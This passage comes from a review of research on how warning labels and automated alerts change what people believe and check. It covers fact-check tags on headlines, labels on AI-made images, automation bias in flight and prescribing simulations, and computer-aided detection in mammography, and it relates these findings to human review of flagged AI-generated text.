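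This suggests another explanation for why the "TRUE" labels worked. In the group that saw them, the unlabelled headlines were four true and four false, the same mix as in the control group. A missing label was therefore no longer a reason to believe a headline more, while a "TRUE" label was. The results may reflect people responding sensibly to this change rather than the labels correcting a bias.

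Labels also helped people tell true from false overall. People were more willing to share true headlines than false ones by 11 percentage points without labels, 23 with "FALSE" labels and 26 with both kinds. The experiments therefore support the claim that warnings raise belief in unmarked items, but not that they make people believe those items too much.

Someone who shares one of the four unlabelled fabrications has still spread a falsehood, however reasonable the inference was. The inference may also be less reliable outside the laboratory. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and until then it circulated untagged beside tagged stories. They also point out that checkers usually reserve warnings for blatant fabrications. A heavily slanted account of a real event would go untagged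 whether or not anyone had checked it, so a missing tag is no evidence about slant, though a reader may count it in the story's favour. A tool that flags doubtful names and dates but rarely catches a false relation between them could lead reviewers to make the same mistake.

### Studies that found no clear spillover

Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it, though several of their studies were too small or too different to rule it out. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,994 people on Mechanical Turk in May 2017 and showed most of them nine headlines, six of them false. Four of the six false headlines carried no tag, a "Disputed" tag or a "Rated false" tag, depending on the group. The "Disputed" tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, and the "Rated false" tag by 0.34 points.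 Both effects were considerably larger than in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues.

In the smaller study, by Clayton and colleagues, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points in the "Disputed" group and 0.04 in the "Rated false" group, and neither rise was statistically significant. On the same four-point scale, the implied truth effect in the experiment with 5,271 people was about 0.03. The estimates are similar, but the smaller study's confidence intervals run from −0.07 to 0.11 for "Disputed" and from −0.05 to 0.16 for "Rated false". Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the precision to detect an effect of that size. Their result is better read as a weak measurement, consistent with a small effect or none, than as a failed replication.

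They also tested a general warning about misleading articles, shown at the start, and it did affect unmarked items. Belief in false headlines fell by 0.08 points and belief in true ones by 0.12, so the warning did not help people tell the two apart. Among people who had seen this warning, though, those who also saw "Rated false" tags on other headlines rated true headlines about 0.17 points higher. This may be a form of implied truth that undid the damage of the general warning, but the evidence is one significant interaction among several that the researchers tested.

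Corrections from ordinary users seem to have even less effect on belief in the uncorrected posts around them. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, analysed a March 2021 survey of 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Each person saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, comments from other users debunked four of the false posts. The comments linked to a fact-check in one of these groups but not in the other. On a four-point scale, belief in the other two false posts rose by 0.04 when the comments had no link and fell by 0.06 when they had one. Neither change was significant, and belief in the true posts hardly changed.

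The corrections in this study had little direct effect that could spill over to other posts. They lowered belief in the posts they were attached to by only 0.01 to 0.16 points, depending on the country and the link, and most of these effects weren't significant either. A missing comment is also weak evidence that a post is true. Few readers would suppose that a stranger checks every post on Facebook and objects to the false ones, though they might suppose that a team of fact-checkers does.

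The largest body of data on warning labels doesn't show whether they make unlabelled posts more believable. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who saw either no labels or labels on a high proportion of the false posts. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, belief fell by 12.9%. According to a summary of the same experiments, *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), these reductions are for posts labelled as false. The results firmly establish that warnings work on labelled posts, but they give no estimate of the effect on unlabelled ones. The designs are also poorly suited to detecting harm, because when most false posts are labelled,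 few unlabelled false posts remain that could gain credibility, and a missing label is good evidence that a post is true.

### Labels on AI-made images

Platforms are now labelling AI-generated media, and the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some of it, but detection is imperfect, so many synthetic images will circulate without one. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the effects of this partial labelling on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 invented Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI, and said whether the event in each picture had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

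Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlabelled images were rated 0.019 higher (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), a change about a fifth as large. As in the headline experiments, some of the increase was justified, because six of the nine unlabelled images were authentic, compared with half of the images in the control group.

Among the unlabelled images, authentic photographs gained 0.024 and AI images 0.011, and only the gain for photographs was significant. The difference between the two gains wasn't significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to tell whether it is real. If it is, the labels mostly helped people recognise genuine pictures. In the second headline experiment, by contrast, false headlines gained more from having no label than true ones did.

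The table puts the studies that measured belief on one scale from 0 to 1, dividing four-point ratings by three where necessary.

| Study | Effect on marked items | Effect on unmarked items |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | −0.032 | +0.011 (true and false) |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" | −0.080 | +0.007 (false only), not significant |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" | −0.113 | +0.013 (false only), not significant |
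| Altay and colleagues, comment without link | −0.003 to −0.027 | +0.013 (false only), not significant |
| Altay and colleagues, comment with link | −0.023 to −0.053 | −0.020 (false only), not significant |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | −0.09 | +0.019 (authentic and AI-made) |

Estimates of the implied truth effect for official-looking labels all fall between about 0.01 and 0.02, even though the labels' effects on the marked items differ by a factor of more than three. This is a reason to doubt the rule of thumb that the implied truth effect is a third of the warning effect. It also suggests that the null and positive results differ mostly in statistical significance and much less in size.

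Larger studies of AI labels have mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI-made images were labelled, the unlabelled content seemed more authentic. Labels also made respondents believe the labelled posts less, even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found only limited evidence that labelled synthetic images made later unlabelled ones look more like human work. The total effect was close to zero, which the researchers attribute to labels implying that unlabelled images are authentic while also reminding people that fakes exist. Separating these two opposing influences takes stronger assumptions than measuring the total effect, but the explanation would account for some of the disagreement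 between studies. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested text and found that labelling some headlines "AI-generated" had no significant effect on the others.

### When a missing label says nothing about truth

In all these experiments, a missing label was at least weak evidence about what people were judging. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) removed that connection in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether the claims in social media posts were true. Some posts had human-made images and others had AI-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image, so the labels showed how an image was made but not whether the claim was true. In a second group, some AI images had no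 label and some human-made images were wrongly labelled. A control group saw no labels.

Participants used the labels as a guide to truth anyway. Compared with the control group, people who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they also rejected more true claims with AI images. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. In the researchers' fitted model, the chance of correctly rejecting such a claim fell by about three percentage points, from roughly 72% to 68%. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without.

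Here the extra belief can't be a reasonable response to better odds that a claim was true, because those odds hadn't changed. This is the clearest evidence of over-trust among these experiments. But if people took a missing label as a sign of truth, they should also have found true claims with human-made images more credible, and they didn't.

Labelling mistakes did not stop people from relying on the labels. Participants who saw some mislabelled images judged claims with AI images roughly as expected if they took a label to mean "false" and saw it on fewer of those images. On claims with human-made images, they were about as accurate as the group whose labels were all correct. But when asked directly about mislabelling, most people said they would lose trust in a labelling system that made even occasional mistakes. Participants got no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to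 notice the mistakes.

### From newsreaders to paid reviewers

The experiment with human-made images is the closest of these to reviewing AI text. Unlike the AI labels in that study, uncertainty flags are at least related to truth, but they miss confident errors. A reviewer who assumes an unflagged claim is true makes the same kind of mistake as a participant who believed a false caption because the photograph was real.

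The effect is less worrying because it is small. In the running example, the flags justify lowering the expected error rate of unflagged claims by about five percentage points. If flags shifted a reviewer's belief by only one or two points, as labels did in these experiments, she would still trust unflagged text too little.

However, an average can hide a larger change in a few people. If the whole rise in the first headline experiment came from the 21.5% who thought that untagged meant verified, their ratings would have gone up by about 0.05 each, though nobody has shown that it did. On a social network, these readers are a minority, so their effect is diluted, but a legal memo may have only one reviewer, and she may make the same assumption.

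Headlines and AI output also lack marks for different reasons. Someone who sees an untagged headline has to guess whether anyone checked it, and "TRUE" labels worked because they showed which headlines had been checked. An AI tool has usually scored every span on the page, so its user has to guess how good the check was. Labelling low-uncertainty claims as verified would not help, because confident errors would get the label too.

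Headlines also come from many publishers, and a fabricated story about one politician is weak evidence about an unrelated story from another outlet. The claims in a memo all come from one model, so three flags on the first page may lead a reviewer to think the model didn't know the subject and to distrust the whole document. Sanderson and colleagues think this kind of scepticism cancelled out the effect in their study, and it could well be stronger when one model wrote everything.

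The biggest difference between these experiments and reviewing AI output is the task. Participants gave quick ratings of posts and weren't asked to look anything up. The researchers measured belief or willingness to share, but a reviewer's job depends on whether she opens the source. A small change in belief affects that only near the point where she decides a claim isn't worth the time. If she looks up any claim she thinks has more than a 2% chance of being wrong, she will still check it when her estimate drops from 5% to 4%, but not when it drops from 2.5% to 1.5%.

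## What do people do when an automated alert stays silent?

The headline experiments measured belief. Researchers in aviation and medicine have for decades also measured checking effort and errors caught, because pilots and doctors depend on alarms that sometimes fail. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't point it out, and commission errors, where she acts on a wrong prompt. A reviewer who leaves "Physics" in the Curie answer because it isn't highlighted makes an omission error. If she changes the highlighted birth year from 1867 to 1868, she makes a commission error.

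### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often silence correctly indicates that nothing is wrong.

In the running example, 40% of the flags mark a real error and 95.3% of the unflagged claims are correct. If the tool raised twice as many false alarms, only 25% of its flags would be right, but 94.7% of the unflagged claims would still be correct. A sensible reviewer would trust the flags less and the unflagged text about as much as before.

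Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's response to an alert is independent of their response to its silence. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the trials the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had an aid that gave spoken alerts. The researchers told students in advance whether the aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect. After every trial, the screen showed whether the student had responded correctly.

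| Aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | Time to respond to a true alert | Students agreed with a correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 82% |

As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid answered its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but stopped treating its silence as an all-clear. They caught 95% of the failures it missed. Their joystick tracking suffered even before anything had gone wrong on the gauge, with an average error of 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

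The aid that raised false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But their tracking error during the silences averaged 243, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. Earlier experiments with simulated drone flights had found similar effects, but the statistical evidence was weak. In one, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms made them look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

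It is less clear that the students had stopped trusting the aid when it was silent. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may lower trust in the whole aid. But Dixon and colleagues also consider another explanation, that the students may have been watching the gauge so they could judge the next alert faster. The last column of the table fits this second explanation better, since students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted correct silences about as often as those with the perfect aid.

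If the result carries over to text, a highlighter with many false alarms could make reviewers read the unflagged lines more closely, which would take more time. The 95% catch rate is more relevant to over-trust, because it shows that people don't automatically assume that no alert means no problem. But these students knew that their aid missed failures, and they found out after each trial whether they had missed one too. Few reviewers of AI text have that knowledge or feedback.

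### An aid that rarely fails

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without a highly but not perfectly reliable aid in a simulated flight task. The details come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*. Most products miss far fewer problems than that aid did, so their users have less reason to stay alert.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 map and gauge events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail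 in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so the students could have caught every failure by checking them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). (Skitka also reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but only the 2.44 figure fits the group's total score.) Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six.

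Even so, the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the unaided group. The aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events where its instructions were correct, and lowered it by about 38 points on the events it did not announce. At those rates, and ignoring the wrong instructions, an aid has to announce about three quarters of events before it does more good than harm. This aid announced 94%, but several of the text checkers described earlier found less than three quarters of the errors.

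That comparison is rough. Skitka counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing an unannounced event, so the scoring was more lenient there. People with a worse aid would probably also have watched the gauges more, as the students with the miss-prone aid did.

The result is more surprising because students with the aid underestimated it. On average, they thought it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, yet they missed many more of the unannounced events than students without it. A trust survey would have shown them to be healthily sceptical, and by this report's definition they did not over-trust the aid's silence.

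Students' beliefs about the aid may still have played some part. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44). Those who thought it had missed more events tended to make fewer omission errors, according to the negative correlation in Skitka's table, although her summary gives the opposite relationship. Distrust may have kept these students watching. But the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and anyone who had caught an unannounced event had just learned that the aid could miss one, so catching events may have caused the distrust.

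### Prescribing software

Medicine offers a closer parallel to text review, because a prescription chart is a list of items that someone has to approve or reject. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) recruited 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing system, entering a list of three or eight medicines per case. In each case, one medicine was an error so serious that a doctor should never make it. The students could look up any medicine in a standard reference built into the system.

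In three cases, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and wrongly warned about a safe one. In the remaining three, the software did no checking, and the researchers told the students this.

| Software | Dangerous medicines missed | Safe medicines withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% | 5.3% |
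| Dangerous medicine unmarked, safe one marked | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The first column gives real values for the break-even formula. Students caught 50.9% of errors without the software (d0), 91.7% of the errors it marked (df) and 22.2% of those it left unmarked (du), so the break-even recall is 28.7/69.5, or 41%. The software marked half of the errors, just above that level, and students using it caught 56% of all errors, compared with 51% without it.

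Along with that small gain, the software led students to withhold many safe medicines. Counting those errors and slips such as mistyped doses, students made about 1.05 errors per case with the software and 0.99 without it. The break-even formula includes only the errors caught, so it omits the harm done when a false flag leads a reviewer to "correct" something that was right.

Every unmarked error in the prescribing study came with a false warning elsewhere in the same case, so the 77.8% figure does not isolate the effect of silence. A student who had just dealt with a warning may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. In the flight task, the unannounced events and the wrong instructions came at separate moments, and people still missed the unannounced events much more often, so false warnings are unlikely to account for the whole effect in the prescribing study. The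 combination is realistic for a reviewer of AI text anyway, since a page can easily have a highlight on a correct date and none on a false claim.

The instructions may also have contributed. Lyell and colleagues told the students that tests had shown the alerts to be "highly accurate" though occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them against the reference. In fact, the alerts were right in only half of the cases that had them. A student who believed the first part of the instructions had some reason to take a missing alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

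The participants were also inexperienced, and no patient was at risk. Lyell and colleagues caution that the size of the effect will differ in working hospitals. Its direction is harder to dismiss, because the same students missed more errors with unreliable software than with no software, in both simple and complex cases.

### Marks that draw attention away

A person can also miss an unmarked item without drawing any conclusion from the missing mark. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked 16 people, half of them military personnel, to search a projected landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. On a simulated helmet display, an arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. The arrows were always right, and participants found mines much faster with an arrow than without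 one.

On a tenth of the trials, the landscape also contained a nuclear device, placed near a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and they gave it higher contrast with the background than the other targets. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, which had no arrow, but 53% of the time when it was near a tank, which had one.

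No arrow ever pointed to a nuclear device, so a missing arrow gave no reason to think that a device was absent. The simplest explanation is that the arrow drew participants' attention to the tank. Each trial ended as soon as the participant reported a target, so the arrow may also have ended the search early. Neither mechanism requires participants to believe that the rest of the landscape is safe. Highlights could have the same effect on a reviewer who fixes a highlighted date and moves on to the next paragraph, even if she knows that the tool misses a lot.

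Later work supports the finding. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, found that informative cues made people worse at finding uncued targets, and the result held up in virtual reality. Irrelevant cues mainly added clutter, and in the virtual-reality version people who saw them performed more like people who saw no cues. The harm therefore seems to come largely from the cue's usefulness, so better flags may not remove it. Trust probably adds to the effect, since Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that the narrowing of attention depended on how reliable the cues were.

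A highlight on a page has at least one advantage over an arrow in a landscape. Readers usually go through text in order, so their eyes will pass over the unflagged sentences even if the highlight draws their attention first, though they may not take in what they read.

### Complacency, workload or economy of effort

Researchers disagree about why people miss events that an automated aid doesn't flag. One explanation is complacency, meaning that people trust the aid too much and stop watching. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that highly accurate automation worsens automation bias, which fits this explanation. The link between omission errors and handing over responsibility in the flight task fits it too. The students' low estimates of the aid's reliability fit it poorly, unless complacency means something other than overestimating that reliability.

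Workload also doesn't seem to fully explain omission errors. Students in a study by Lyell and colleagues made them at a high rate with only one task to do. According to the paper, the prevailing view in the field was that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complex cases made a significant difference. The test of complexity was weak, however, because the complex cases turned out to be no harder. Without software, students missed 48% of the errors in them, compared with 46% in the simple ones. In the flight task, which did involve several tasks at once, students with the aid found the work just as difficult as those without it.

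People may also be saving effort sensibly, as in the normative reliance that Alberdi and colleagues describe. The students with the miss-prone aid support this view, since they moved their attention to the gauge when the aid's silence became uninformative. Medical students who took part for two cinema vouchers, with no patient to harm, may also have reasonably decided that looking up eight medicines wasn't worth the trouble.

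But someone who saves effort sensibly should gain something from it. The aided students in the flight task kept the circle on target no better than the others, and they reported trying just as hard. They did respond correctly to more of the announced events, so they may have gained something there, but glancing at the gauges between announcements would have taken little effort.

Some errors don't come from saving effort. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect called "looking but not seeing". Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found something similar in airline-style simulations, where pilots explaining their decisions remembered seeing cues that had not been there. Anyone reading a log of these people's clicks or eye movements would conclude that they had checked diligently.

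These explanations can all be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. The experiments provide stronger evidence that people change their attention and effort than that they overestimate the aid's reliability, though most discussion of over-trust focuses on the latter.

### Training, partners and accountability

If misplaced belief were the main cause, telling people about the problem should help. In a second experiment, Skitka tested this on 144 students, who flew a shorter version of the task alone or in pairs. Skitka told some only that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told others that they must. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

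Neither training, a second crew member, nor the "Verify" prompt significantly reduced omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Hearing about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The prompt could hardly have prevented omissions, because it appeared only when the aid announced something. A reminder attached to a highlight in a document has the same limitation.

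The failure of the second crew member is a warning for organisations that plan to add another reviewer. Both members were responsible for watching the display, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so she was not giving it her full attention. Real second reviewers tend to have other work too.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether they had been made accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. These pilots may just be more careful, in which case an employer can't get the same result by telling reviewers they will be held accountable for mistakes.

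In 2017, Lyell and colleagues listed several other attempts, including exposing people to automation failures during training, and judged that interventions had had little success. Romeo and Conti (2025), in a systematic review of automation bias in work with AI, note that full automation is often impractical in justice, business and healthcare, which leaves people supervising fallible systems. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) re-examined how an aid's mix of errors affects trust and dependence, using a simulated drone that had to avoid collisions.

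The high catch rate in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues is an exception to this record. Their students had an accurate description of how the aid failed, feedback after every trial, and misses too frequent to overlook. The experiment doesn't show which of these kept the students watching. If it was the frequency of misses, the finding has little practical use, because nobody would buy an aid that missed four failures in five, as this one did. But the maker of a good tool could provide an accurate description and regular feedback.

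## Do radiologists miss what the software does not mark?

Radiologists have worked with something very like flagged text since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for breast screening. The software searches a mammogram, a breast X-ray, for patterns that may be cancer and marks each one. The radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

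*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes how one such product, ImageChecker, put a triangle on clusters of tiny calcium deposits and an asterisk on masses, and made the mark larger where its score for malignancy was higher. The settings in the study aimed to mark about 85% of masses and 98% of calcium clusters, with around 2.5 false marks per woman. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that screening finds, so nearly all marks are false alarms. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Flagged text similarly has many marks on harmless material and some real problems left unmarked.

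Because the software raises so many false alarms, the absence of a mark can be more informative than a mark. In Gilbert and colleagues' sample from two British screening centres, 85 of 10,096 women (0.84%) had a cancer that was visible enough for the original screening to find. The software marked 80 of these 85 in the right place and left 36% of normal mammograms unmarked, so a mammogram with no marks had at most about a 0.14% chance of containing such a cancer. But the software had marked the right place in only 17% of the cancers that came to light later, some of which were probably invisible at the time. An unmarked mammogram was therefore good evidence that a woman did not have a cancer of the kind radiologists usually find anyway, but weak evidence that she had no other cancer.

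Readers using the software called back 82% of the women whose cancer it had marked and 15% of those whose cancer it hadn't. As Strigini and colleagues cautioned, such a gap doesn't show that missing marks misled anyone, since the unmarked cancers were mostly harder to see. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that their readers weren't misled, because they called back 29 women with unmarked cancers. That doesn't follow either, since the same readers might have found 40 without the software. Testing whether missing marks mislead readers requires comparing their results on the same cancers with and without the software.

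### Twenty cancers without a correct mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made that comparison in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They started from a British trial in which 50 readers (radiologists and other trained staff) judged 180 sets of mammograms with and without the CAD program ImageChecker. The software made no significant difference to the average result, but it had failed on only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to study its failures. The researchers therefore put together 60 new sets, 30 of them with cancer, and chose the cancers so that the software had failed on 20. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine.

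Twenty readers from the trial judged the new sets of mammograms with the software's marks. Nobody told them the software would fail much more often than before. They found only 52% of the cancers. The software might have misled them, or the cancers might just have been hard to see, so the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same mammograms without the software.

| Mammograms | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
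|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software found fewer than half as many of the nine completely unmarked cancers as readers without it. All 20 readers with the software passed two of these cancers as normal, while six of the 19 readers without it called back one of the two women and four called back the other. Some of the nine cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers looked at all 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers dropped six cancers as probably invisible based on their judgements. Readers with the software found an average of 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. The difference was still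 highly significant, but only five cancers were left.

The comparison is weak because different people read in each condition and nobody assigned them at random. This may have affected the results. In the first row of the table, the readers with software did nine points worse even on cancers that it had marked correctly, and a correct mark shouldn't make a cancer harder to find. That difference wasn't significant, but if it arose because these readers were generally less inclined to call women back, the same tendency would explain part of the gap on the other cancers. Subtracting nine points leaves a gap of 16 points for cancers with no marks and only four for cancers with marks elsewhere. After this rough correction, the evidence for harm comes mostly from mammograms on which the software marked nothing.

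Some of the readers also overestimated the software's recall, which is over-trust in the strict sense. The software had missed about three cancers in ten in the original trial, and it missed two in three in the new set. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought it missed the same share as before, and five said the marks had been more useful this time because fewer of them were distracting. The researchers were partly responsible, because they had picked readers with experience of a better tool and concealed the change.

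Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could have led readers to miss a cancer. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The original trial offers some support for the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a normal mammogram without the software tended to move towards the correct "no recall" decision when they saw it with the software, and the researchers think the lack of marks reassured them. The last row of the table is consistent with this, as readers wrongly called back 6% of unmarked normal cases with the software, compared with 12% without it. The same reassurance would spare healthy women unnecessary tests but also lead readers to miss unmarked cancers.

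### The same radiologists, reading twice

Other studies had the same people read with and without software, which avoids comparing different groups of readers. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, mixed 89 normal mammograms with 31 that screening had passed as negative, from women who developed cancer within two years. Nineteen radiologists read the whole set without software, then read it again with software one or two weeks later.

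The software left 16 of the cancers unmarked, which gives 304 readings of unmarked cancers in each session. The radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of those readings (25%) without the software and in 31 (10%) with it.

The paper is better known for its positive result, that the software raised the share of cancers found from 32.2% to 42.1%. Ciatto and colleagues got the higher figure by counting only changes from "negative" without the software to "positive" with it on a marked cancer. A radiologist who suspected an unmarked cancer in the first session and dismissed it in the second still counted as having found it. The paper used this rule because manufacturers intend the software to add suspicions and never to remove them, but the counts of 77 and 31 suggest that these radiologists didn't use it that way. Including the net loss of 46 readings lowers the total with software from 248 to at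 most 202 out of 589, or 34.3%, which removes most of the improvement.

The software session always came second, so part of the drop on unmarked cancers could come from readers becoming stricter, or from ordinary inconsistency. A study summarised by the medical news site Patient Care also found a larger drop than gain. Of the cancers the software marked, doctors found 82.7% without its help and 83.1% with it. Of the cancers it didn't mark, they found 37.4% without its help and 30.1% with it. On those figures, the software raised detection by 0.4 points for marked cancers and lowered it by 7.3 points for unmarked ones, so it would have to mark about 95% of cancers before doctors found more with it than without it.

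### Which readers gained and which lost

An average of zero, as in the British trial, can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the trial's data to look for them. They measured how difficult each cancer was by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's ability without the software as:

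ability = share of cancers called back − share of normal cases called back

A reader who calls women back at random scores 0, and one who never makes a mistake scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of a correct decision from ability and difficulty. They fitted it once with the software and once without, and looked at where the two predictions differed.

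The software raised the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the six strongest readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

There is only weak evidence that experts do worse on difficult cancers because they trust software that misses them. The strongest readers made 36 correct decisions out of 89 on these cancers without the software, so a loss of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 decisions by six people. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where the model showed an effect, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

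Regression to the mean is another concern. The six readers were selected because they scored well without the software, so their scores probably reflected some luck that wouldn't carry over to the other session. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters, because ability didn't correlate significantly with the share of cancers a reader found. But the p-value was 0.08, so the two may still be related.

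The reanalysis also does not tie the loss to missing marks. When Povyakalo and colleagues split the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no significant change in either group, and their model estimated the largest harm among correctly marked cancers. The study is good evidence that an average can hide large differences, but weaker evidence about which radiologists do worse when the software fails to mark a cancer.

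### Searching less of the image

Laboratory experiments are less realistic but allow more control. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained people who weren't radiologists to spot cancers pasted into normal mammograms. A red box represented the software's mark. On mammograms with cancer, the box surrounded the cancer 60% of the time, appeared in the wrong place 20% of the time, and was missing 20% of the time. The researchers told participants that the box would probably show the cancer if there was one, but could be wrong or missing.

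The table shows the percentage of cancers that participants missed. Each experiment had 24 participants, and the figures for reading without software come from separate experiments with different people.

| Task | No software | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, in 2% of images | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| One known cancer, in 50% of images | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
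| Several kinds of mass, cancers rare | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| Several kinds of mass, masses in 50% of images | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |

In the first row, participants missed a quarter of the cancers that the software left unmarked, two and a half times the share missed by people who had no software. Across all the cancers, they missed about 11.5% with the software and 10.2% without it, so the boxes did not reduce misses overall. The break-even recall from the earlier formula is 69%, and the software marked 60% of the cancers.

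In the third row, however, people with the software missed fewer of the unboxed cancers than people without it. But they also reported a mass in about a third of the empty, unboxed images, compared with 13% in the experiment without software. People who report masses that often will catch more cancers whatever the software does. Across the experiments, a correct box helped and a misplaced box hurt, but the amount of harm from a missing box varied.

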